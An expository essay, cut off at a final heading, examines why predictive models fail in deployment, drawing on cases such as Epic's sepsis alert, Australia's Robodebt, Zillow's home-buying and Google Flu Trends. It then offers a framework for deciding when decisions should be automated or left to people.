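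The share of a model's alarms that are right depends on how common the disease is in the group tested. If the developers test the model on 500 ill and 500 healthy people and it raises 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, 89% of its alarms are right. At a clinic where 2% of people have the disease, only 14% of the same model's alarms will be right. An alarm there still raises the chance of disease from 2% to 14%, which may well justify a cheap second test but would be a poor reason for surgery. A fraud alarm with the same 14% chance of being right would also be a poor reason for an investigation.

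### When use changes the cases

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. A different mix of ill and healthy people is a simple form of it. Other forms are harder to see. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models that detected pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital but not reliably in those from another, because the hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways.

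The model's own predictions can also cause a shift. IBM wanted to know who might resign so that it could offer them a pay rise or some other reason to stay. Suppose the model identifies 100 employees, half of whom would leave. The company raises their pay and only 20 leave. The prediction now looks wrong, although it was right and useful. If the company refits the model to the new records without accounting for the pay rises, the model will predict that few such employees leave. The company may then stop the rises, and half of these employees will leave. This is the same error as in the asthma example, except that the model's earlier predictions led to the misleading pattern.

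Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. This makes a model harder to evaluate. Obermeyer and colleagues had to check that the care programme had not greatly improved patients' health during the year they studied. If it had, the patients with the highest scores would have looked healthier because of the programme, and their scores would have seemed too high.

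Some predictions look right because acting on them shapes the data used to check them. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a year, and the police record 40 of them in a district they patrol heavily and 20 in one they don't. If they assign patrols using a model fitted to recorded crime, they will patrol the first district heavily again, and next year's records will again show 40 and 20. The results return to the model each year, as in feedback control, but the records depend on where police patrol. The loop therefore holds steady at the wrong value, like cruise control with a faulty speedometer.

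### Why the errors last, and when more data help

Many of these errors can go unnoticed for years because the people responsible never get a clear sign of them. IBM has to wait six months to learn whether an employee resigned. A court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A hospital learns whether its patient with asthma survived, but the treatment affected the outcome. The health-spending model's results arrived every year and agreed with its predictions because both measured spending.

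Collecting more of the same records corrects only errors that come from chance. In one of the civil war studies, the test data contained just 11 outbreaks of war. The model's AUC was 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, so the model might have been excellent or fairly poor. More outbreaks would have narrowed that range. More patients would also have shown that the coin-flip measurement matched outcomes only by chance, since the probability of it matching 20 outcomes is less than one in a million.

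In the bail example, more data would make the wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it. With 60 released defendants, the estimate of 10% has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 4 percentage points. With 6,000, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, but the true rate would still be 22%. Likewise, ten times as many insurance claims would only give a better estimate of spending, and ten times as many old pneumonia records would confirm the asthma rule. More old records don't help with distribution shift either, although recent ones from the place where the model will be used may.

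Correcting these errors requires a different kind of data, such as measurements of health instead of cost, or outcomes for people whom the usual decision would have kept out of the records. These outcomes can be hard to get. A trial that sent randomly chosen pneumonia patients with asthma home would show their real risk, but no hospital could run it. Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to get better data is usually unethical. For cases where experts almost always agree, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from the experts' decisions instead of the missing outcomes. But if the experts all make the same mistake, the model will make it too.

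## How well prediction systems have performed in use

A developer's own test can miss most of the errors described above, because the test data often have the same faults as the training data. Independent evaluations, public inquiries and company accounts are more informative. The systems they cover range from models that were barely more accurate than a guess to weather models that now beat the best conventional forecasts.

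### Predicting how children's lives turn out

A long-running survey, originally called the Fragile Families study, has followed children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. Interviewers collected thousands of facts about each family at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017 researchers used the survey for a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used the data up to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, material hardship in the household and whether a parent had been laid off.

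The organizers split the age-15 answers into three parts, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Teams trained their models on one part and saw their running scores on another, and the organizers kept the third for the final test. The score was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{the model's total squared error}}{\text{total squared error from always guessing the average}}$$

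so a perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores listed in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) are 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A score of 0.23 sounds modest, and in practice it means even less than it seems to. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so it falls by only about 12%. For layoffs it falls by 1.5%.

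The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple regression that used four variables chosen by an expert. Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the technique. It is more likely that the survey lacked important facts about the families that were hard to predict, or that their outcomes depended on events after age 9, than that the teams picked poor algorithms. If the algorithms had been at fault, different ones should have failed on different families.

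Because six outcomes could be an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same survey. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models on data from half of the families. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height ($R^2$ of 0.62) and household income (0.53).

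Cantrell and colleagues then compared each winning model with a regression on a single variable. The median gain in $R^2$ was 0.01. The gain for height was 0.29 over a regression on the child's sex alone, mostly because tall children tend to become tall teenagers. A regression on both sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the winning model.

The study used standard methods, and it is unclear how newer ones would do on this survey. Cantrell and colleagues name TabPFN, a model pretrained on many different tables of data, as promising. Other researchers have changed the data as well as the methods. The life2vec project trained a language-style model on the registry records of six million Danes and found that the order of events in a life helps to predict death and some other outcomes. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a similar approach for smaller surveys, which writes each event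 as a sentence and trains an existing language model on the result. More records do not always improve predictions. Cantrell and colleagues cite a comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large registry, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

### A hospital alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic medical records, sells a model that gives each hospital patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which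 involved sepsis.

Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised an alarm in 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Part of the gap between the AUC figures comes from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's announcement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

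In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from many small decision trees, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems that had retrained it. To compare the sites, they set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

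| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers the alarm | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better at every site than the first, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 when run silently on the same patients. Its correct alarms typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But a score of 20 would trigger an alarm only in Michigan, so a hospital can't use another's threshold. The last column matters because the evaluation left out patients who became septic before the end of the first hour, when the model's scores are unreliable unless a blood count is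 available. In Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only about 42% of all cases.

The AUC also depends on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. The usual method takes each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and everyone else's highest score during the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alarms for every true one. But that method ignores an alarm that sounds on Monday if the patient becomes septic on Thursday, even though a nurse has to respond to it. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one.

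Hospitals often mute repeated alarms to reduce the burden on staff. In the same data, muting them for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms caused later correct ones to be muted.

A third evaluation found that much of a sepsis model's measured performance came from easy cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham with a locally trained model. The AUC was 0.89 overall under the definition used in training, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis, so ranking them below the others raised the overall figure. The overall AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition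 of sepsis.

None of these studies measured whether the alarms saved lives. One randomized trial suggests that even a weak model can help if staff have a good way of responding. In 2022 Tarabichi and colleagues reported on 598 patients in MetroHealth's emergency department. For about half of them, chosen at random, the first version's warnings went to doctors and a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and covered only one hospital, and the pharmacist's involvement may have helped as much as the model did.

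### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt used a single division, rather than machine learning, to infer people's past income, and it failed much worse than any model above. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system divided a person's annual pay by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the reported earnings were right, and it demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

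Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job and claims benefit for the other half. Annual pay is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. The person correctly reported no earnings while on benefit, but the system inferred A$1,000 in every one of those 13 fortnights:

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| True earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
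| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Suppose, in a simplified case, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Inferred earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$5,850 for a person who owes nothing. Checking the annual total against the tax records would not reveal the error, because that total is correct.

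Averaging works only for people with steady pay, whereas benefits are largely meant for people without it. The researcher who analysed averaging for the Royal Commission writes on Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy blog, that it was especially unsuitable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide. A payslip could have corrected the figure, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves.

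The scheme began in 2015. By the end of 2016 it was being publicly criticised as inaccurate, and the department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it. It ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. By then, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

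The Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) found that the scheme was flawed from the outset. Officials knew before it started that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people. It found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. The error lasted more than four years even though people noticed it early, and an outside check failed partly because it relied on information from the department it was checking.

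The government eventually cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share it, and that the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

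### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018. It used models to predict what a home would sell for some months later, made the owner an offer, did light repairs and put the home back on the market. In its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2021, it announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

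The programme made a profit of 5.76% on the homes sold in the second quarter but was expected to make a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Management said its price forecasts had been too high at some times and too low at others, by much more than it had modelled as possible. The pandemic had first frozen the housing market and then driven up prices at a record rate. The home-buying business lost $881 million before tax in 2021, according to the company's annual report.

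Zillow learned how wrong each prediction was only when the home sold. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, so it was buying homes much faster than it was finding out whether its predictions were right. Sellers could also take advantage of its errors. If a third of the offers are 5% too low, a third are right and a third are 5% too high, and the owners who get low offers refuse them, the buyer overpays by 2.5% on average, even though its valuations have no bias. The models may not have been the only problem. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that it had also raised the models' offers to buy more homes.

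### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of a week or two. In 2008 Google launched a service that estimated the current share from search queries. Its engineers had chosen the 45 queries, out of 50 million common ones, that best matched the CDC's past figures. The model underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised it. Lazer and colleagues (2014) reported in *Science* that the revised model's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

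*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer, 2022) compares Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicts that the share of doctor visits related to flu this week will equal the most recent share observed. From 2007 to 2015, Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.38 percentage points, and the simple rule's by 0.20.

The rule always lags when an epidemic starts or peaks. If the share goes from 2% to 3% to 4%, the rule predicts 2% and then 3%, so it is one percentage point too low each time. But it starts again from each new observation, so its errors can't build up for two years as Google's did. Like feedback in a brake, it uses new measurements to correct errors, although it corrects only the estimate and has no effect on the flu.

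The search data were still useful when combined with official figures. Google's service was designed to produce estimates before the official figures came out. Lazer and colleagues tested a model that combined these estimates with older CDC figures and corrected for Google's recent errors. Its average error was 0.232 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google's estimates alone and 0.311 for a model based on the older CDC figures. Google had a steady supply of measurements it could have used to correct its predictions, but it made too little use of them.

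### Weather forecasts

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates its changes from the laws of physics. A machine-learned model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) presented such a model, GraphCast, and compared it with the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, generally considered the best in the world. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length tested. The European centre put its own learned model into regular service in February 2025, alongside the physical one.

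Weather suits data-driven prediction unusually well. Forecasters can measure their errors everywhere within days, and the forecast doesn't change the weather. They see the outcome whatever they predicted, whereas courts and lenders don't see how the people they refused bail or a loan would have behaved. Each new forecast also starts from fresh observations, so yesterday's error does not simply carry over. Learned models still mostly rely on conventional systems to turn those observations into the complete picture of the atmosphere that a forecast starts from.

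Learned weather models perform less well on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed all hurricanes of categories 3 to 5 from a model's training data and then gave it the early stages of category 5 storms. It consistently forecast storms that were too weak. Such errors are dangerous because a false all-clear can keep people from evacuating. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast strong storms in that basin, apparently because it had learned from similar ones elsewhere.

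In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness on real heat, cold and wind events that broke the local records of the training period. The European physical model was more accurate than GraphCast and two other families of learned models at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models underestimated both the heat of hot records and the cold of cold ones, and their errors grew the further an event exceeded the old record. The physical model uses laws of physics that still apply on a day hotter than any before, when patterns fitted to past days may no longer hold.

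These tests used models from 2022 to 2023, and newer ones may do better. Some severe storms also resemble those in the training data. In a preliminary comparison for the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, five-day forecasts of storm position from Google DeepMind's newer model were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main US physical model. The comparison tested where storms went, and many past storms have taken similar paths, so it provides little evidence about storms of unprecedented strength.

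### The people whom models replace

A hospital or court that rejects a model usually relies on a person's judgement instead. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1950s. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in which experts and a statistical rule had predicted the same things, such as a diagnosis, success in a course or a return to crime. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Experts did worse relative to the rules when they had interviewed the person, although an interview seems to provide the sort of information that a formula lacks.

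Most of these rules were simple, and many were weighted sums of a few facts. Their main advantage is probably consistency, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. A crude model may therefore be worth using where the alternative is unaided judgement, even if its accuracy looks poor.

A formula can predict better than experts and still be too inaccurate for some decisions. If experts are right 60% of the time and a formula 66%, the formula is wrong about one person in three. That might be good enough to decide who gets a reminder call before a court date, but it would be a terrible basis for jailing anyone. Error rates this high may be a reason to collect better information, or to choose a decision that does less damage when the prediction is wrong.

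Comparisons with judges are harder, because nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) presents a way to detect some mistakes anyway. The method relies on New York City assigning cases to bail judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

Suppose a strict judge jails everyone in a certain group. A lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and 10 of them miss court. The group's rate of missing court is then at most 20%, even if all 10 who stayed in jail would have missed it too. If the strict judge releases people from another group, 30% of whom miss court, the judge is jailing the safer group and releasing the riskier one. A strict judge who predicted accurately would jail the riskier group first, so strictness can't explain this. The judge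 must be making a prediction mistake, unless the judge has some other reason to treat the two groups differently. The analyst therefore has to assume which characteristics a judge might care about for their own sake.

Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind about the risk of misconduct. This is a minimum because the test counts decisions as mistaken only if no plausible assumption about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released could justify them. In simulations, an algorithm improved on these judges when it took over only the decisions in which they made such mistakes. Whether it should also take over their other decisions depended on how much weight society gives to avoiding unnecessary detention relative to preventing missed court dates.

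## Deciding which case applies

Most of the failures described above came to light only after the systems had been in use for months or years. A hospital or welfare office has to judge a system before relying on it. Seven questions make that easier:

1. How soon does an error show?
2. How many similar cases will there be?
3. How stable is the process?
4. Does the system measure the quantity that matters?
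5. What is the most that one error can cost?
6. Can anyone undo the action?
7. How much time does a person have to respond?

### Whether errors come to light

Psychologists have asked similar questions about human experts. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein the skill of firefighters and nurses, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, while experts making long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Experts' confidence is a poor guide, because people without real skill can feel just as sure.

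How much a delay in detecting errors matters depends on how fast harm builds up. An anti-lock brake detects a mistake within milliseconds, well before the wheel can lock. For a system that handles many people, a useful measure is the number of decisions it makes before the first results arrive. An office that scores 1,000 people a month and needs six months to complete an investigation will have scored 6,000 people before it learns how the first cases turned out.

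The number of similar cases determines how much a good record proves. If a system's true error rate is $p$, the chance that it makes no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 300 cases without an error show only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free cases. An insulin pump that takes a reading every five minutes gets 288 readings a day, although neighbouring readings are far from independent, whereas a flood-warning service may have one severe flood to predict in a decade.

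Feedback and prediction depend on different things staying the same. An anti-lock brake tolerates changes in friction, but it relies on friction peaking at a small wheel slip, which is why it does badly on gravel. A learned model relies on the whole relation between the recorded facts and the outcome staying the same. Kahneman and Klein therefore include a low chance that conditions will change among their five requirements for using an algorithm. The others are confidence in the list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and enough benefit to justify the cost.

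Fast and plentiful feedback doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. A New York physician in the early 20th century was known for detecting typhoid before anyone else could by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions were always right because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is accurate and plentiful.

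*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn with the one in which they apply the lesson. One example is a manager who hires people by a test score. The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, which is the problem of selective labels. The best candidates may stop applying without the manager noticing, which is a distribution shift. New employees may also do well because they got excellent mentors, just as pneumonia patients with asthma did well because they got intensive care.

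Hogarth and colleagues point out that predictions may be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. But in a kind environment, a manager can measure how bad the predictions are and decide accordingly, whereas in a wicked one the measured error rate may be wrong.

### What one error can do

Varshney sorts uses of machine learning into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where an error can do serious harm, cases are often few, and the training data may not represent them. Type B includes choosing the top story on a news site or how much to compress a video, where an error does little harm and the company can test its model on millions of clicks. A low average error is a good enough aim for Type B but not for Type A.

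Varshney and Alemzadeh use three groups instead: physical systems such as surgical robots, decisions about people, and information products such as spam filters. In decisions about people, the bad outcomes are usually few and obvious. A surgical robot can go wrong in too many ways to list, so Alemzadeh and other researchers searched 14 years of US adverse event reports to find out which failures had hurt patients. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's examples, the uses where errors are most serious also tend to have the most uncertainty, so users tend to have the least evidence about a system where they most need it.

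The worst outcome also depends on whose losses are counted. A lender loses money on a bad loan, while a creditworthy applicant it rejects may lose a house or a business. If the lender sets the model's loss function, that function may omit the applicant's loss.

Reversibility matters because an action that someone can undo is partly an experiment. A brake controller can restore pressure a moment after releasing it. Injected insulin can't be removed, but eating sugar can counteract some of it. An office can refund a wrongful debt, though a refund years later doesn't undo what happened to the person in the meantime.

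### How much time a person has

A system can automate some steps and leave others to people, so the question about time applies to each step separately. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. On a widely used ten-level scale, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests an action, at level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person.

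An anti-lock brake automates all four steps at a high level. A sepsis alert automates gathering and analysis but leaves treatment to the staff. A welfare office that investigates everyone above a cut-off score has automated the choice as well, even if an employee signs the letters. Time limits can also make a level misleading. If a person needs ten minutes to check a decision but has only ten seconds to veto it, level 6 is little different from full automation.

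Time to review a decision helps only if the reviewer has the skill to judge it. Kahneman and Klein find that professionals are often expert in some parts of their work but not in others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. So even with weeks to review a score, a fraud officer may improve on it only slightly.

### Comparing expected costs

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected cost. Their method uses how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, the costs of wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, and the probability that a failure is present.

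A simpler version has one kind of error and allows for slow responses. Let $L$ be the loss if the response is wrong or too late. Automation responds wrongly with probability $p_a$. A person fails to respond in time with probability $q$, and one who does respond in time is wrong with probability $p_h$. The expected costs are

$$C_{\text{automation}} = p_a L, \qquad C_{\text{person}} = [q + (1-q)p_h]\,L$$

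Since $L$ is a factor in both expected losses, automation has the lower one when $p_a < q + (1-q)p_h$. Even a person who never makes a mistake cannot bring the expected loss below $qL$.

When a wheel runs onto ice during braking, it locks faster than almost any driver can react, so $q$ is high. If $q$ is 0.95 and $p_h$ is 0.2, the driver's expected loss is $0.96L$. Even a perfectly skilled driver would have an expected loss of $0.95L$. A controller that fails in one such event in 100 has an expected loss of $0.01L$.

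Staff usually have hours to respond to a patient who is developing sepsis, so $q$ might be 0.05. If $p_h$ is again 0.2, relying on staff gives an expected loss of $0.24L$. The first version of Epic's model missed 67% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so treating patients on its alarms alone would give an expected loss of $0.67L$, nearly three times as much, before counting false alarms.

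Hospitals use such an alert to prompt staff, so they should compare staff who have the alert with staff who don't. At the Michigan rates, 1,000 hospitalizations include about 70 with sepsis and 180 with an alarm. Staff who miss 24% of cases would miss about 17 of the 70. If the alert catches a third of those 17, five or six patients benefit, and staff make up to 180 extra checks. If it catches only patients whom staff already suspected, the checks achieve nothing. The alert's value therefore depends on how far its mistakes overlap with those of the staff, which its own error rate doesn't measure.

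Expected loss also doesn't show whether errors happen separately or all at once. If clerks handle 10,000 cases, each with an independent 1% chance of error, they will almost certainly make between 70 and 130 errors. A single rule with a 1% chance of being wrong in every case has the same expected number of errors, 100, but will make either none or 10,000. Robodebt's averaging rule made the same mistake for several hundred thousand people.

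### When nobody knows the error rate

The comparison requires a value for $p_a$, and often there isn't a trustworthy one. But the choice may not depend on the exact value. The brake controller in the example could fail in up to 95% of such events and still do better than the driver.

Suppose a new alert missed 10% of cases where its developers tested it, but could miss anywhere from 5% to 60% at the hospital. The staff miss 24%, which lies inside that range, so either could be the better choice. If the hospital lets the alert decide and its true miss rate is 60%, the hospital loses $0.36L$ more than it would have with its staff. If the staff decide and the alert's true miss rate is 5%, the hospital loses $0.19L$ more than it would have with the alert. A hospital that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will keep the staff in charge.

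A probabilist would take a weighted average of the possible rates. With equal weight on every rate from 5% to 60%, the average is 32.5%, which also favours the staff. But with 80% of the weight on a rate of 10% and the rest on a rate of 60%, the average is 20%, which favours the alert. The choice then depends on weights that the hospital can only guess.

The hospital can narrow the range by running the alert silently on its own patients and comparing its output with later diagnoses. A welfare office can do the same with a fraud score only if it investigates some people at random, because otherwise it never learns whether people with low scores committed fraud.

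### Five systems compared

The table applies the seven questions to five systems. A controller adjusts the insulin pump automatically, and the flood warning combines river gauge readings with a forecast.

| | Anti-lock brakes | Insulin pump | Sepsis alert | Welfare-fraud score | Flood warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before an error shows | Milliseconds | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Months, or never for low scores | Hours to days |
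| Similar repetitions | Many in each stop | 288 readings a day | Thousands of patients | Many scores, few known outcomes | Many forecasts, few severe floods |
| Stability | High on paved roads | Varies with exercise and illness | Differs between hospitals | Rules and people's lives change | Doubtful for record floods |
| Right quantity measured? | Nearly: wheel speed for slip | Yes, with a lag | Partly: definitions of sepsis differ | No: past findings stand in for fraud | Yes for river level, no for damage |
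| Worst cost of one error | Fatal crash | Coma or death | Death | Wrongful loss of income | Many deaths |
| Reversible? | Yes, almost at once | Partly | False alarm yes, missed case often not | Money yes, ordeal no | False alarm yes, missed flood no |
| Time for a person | None | Minutes to hours, if awake | Usually hours | Weeks | From under an hour to days |
| Suitable arrangement | Automatic control | Automatic control with dose limits | Advice to staff | No action on the score alone | Automatic forecast, early precautions |

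The worst harm an error could cause does not by itself determine whether automatic control is suitable. An error by an anti-lock brake can kill, yet the brake is the best suited of the five to automatic control because it nearly always corrects an error before any harm occurs. A fraud score is less likely to kill anyone, but it does badly on almost every other question.

Each pattern of answers points to a different safeguard:

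- If errors show at once, the system can reverse its actions and nobody could react in time, automatic control is the best choice. It needs fixed limits on what it may do and a backup controller in case a sensor fails.
- If errors show late but a person has both time and information that the system lacks, the system should refer uncertain cases to that person, who should also be able to override the rest.
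- If the decision cannot wait and one kind of error is much worse than the other, a hedged decision limits the damage. A town can clear its lowest streets before it is sure of a flood.
- If errors are cheap and cases are plentiful, the system can act on its average accuracy, with monitoring to detect changes.
- If outcomes stay hidden or the measured quantity is the wrong one, monitoring will only compare the system with the same faulty records. The operator needs better data first, for instance from random checks, and should not automate the decision until then.

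Many systems need more than one of these. An insulin pump limits each dose and also has an alarm that wakes its user.

### The case for formulas in unpredictable settings

Advocates of statistical prediction could object that these questions set too strict a standard for models. Human judgement does worst in unpredictable settings, so unpredictability may be a reason to prefer a formula. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Goldberg (1970), in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, not to the true diagnoses. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The clinicians applied their own reasoning inconsistently, and the formulas removed that inconsistency.

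Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms have a clear advantage in two very different situations. The first is where cues are weak and people use them inconsistently. They consider personal lending an example, and hold that algorithms have made it fairer, faster and cheaper. The second is where the task is so predictable that people err mainly through occasional inattention, as with automatic trains at airports.

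This argument is strong where someone has to decide anyway and the outcomes are mostly visible. It doesn't settle which information a model should be allowed to use. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on loans for solar panels in rural India, where including the applicant's surname made predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate. Surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste, and using them made the decisions less fair. The argument is also weaker where doing nothing is an option. A welfare office, for example, can check people at random or ask for payslips instead of relying on a poor score or an officer's hunch.

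### Simple rules in a changing world

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, one of the researchers behind the flu comparison in the previous section, accepts that formulas can beat experts but argues for very simple ones where conditions are unstable. The reasoning rests on a standard result in statistics:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the error that remains however much data a method has, and variance is the error that comes from fitting it to one particular sample. Suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, because it has nothing to fit. A complex model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 16, so its total error before noise is 17, compared with 9 for the rule. With four times as many cases, the model's variance falls to about 4 and its total error to about 5, which makes it better than the rule. But if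 the process changes every few years, the old cases go out of date before enough new ones accumulate.

Gigerenzer often uses the example of an investor who divides money equally among the available assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 more elaborate methods and found none that was consistently better. They estimated that, for a portfolio of 25 assets, a standard optimizing method would need about 250 years of monthly data to outperform equal division.

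A simple rule still has to suit its setting, because simplicity reduces variance but does not correct false assumptions. Hogarth and colleagues attribute the success of simple rules to features of the environment that the rules exploit, such as cues that carry much of the same information. Robodebt's averaging was about as simple as a rule can be, but it failed because it relied on a false assumption.

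### The argument against predictive optimization

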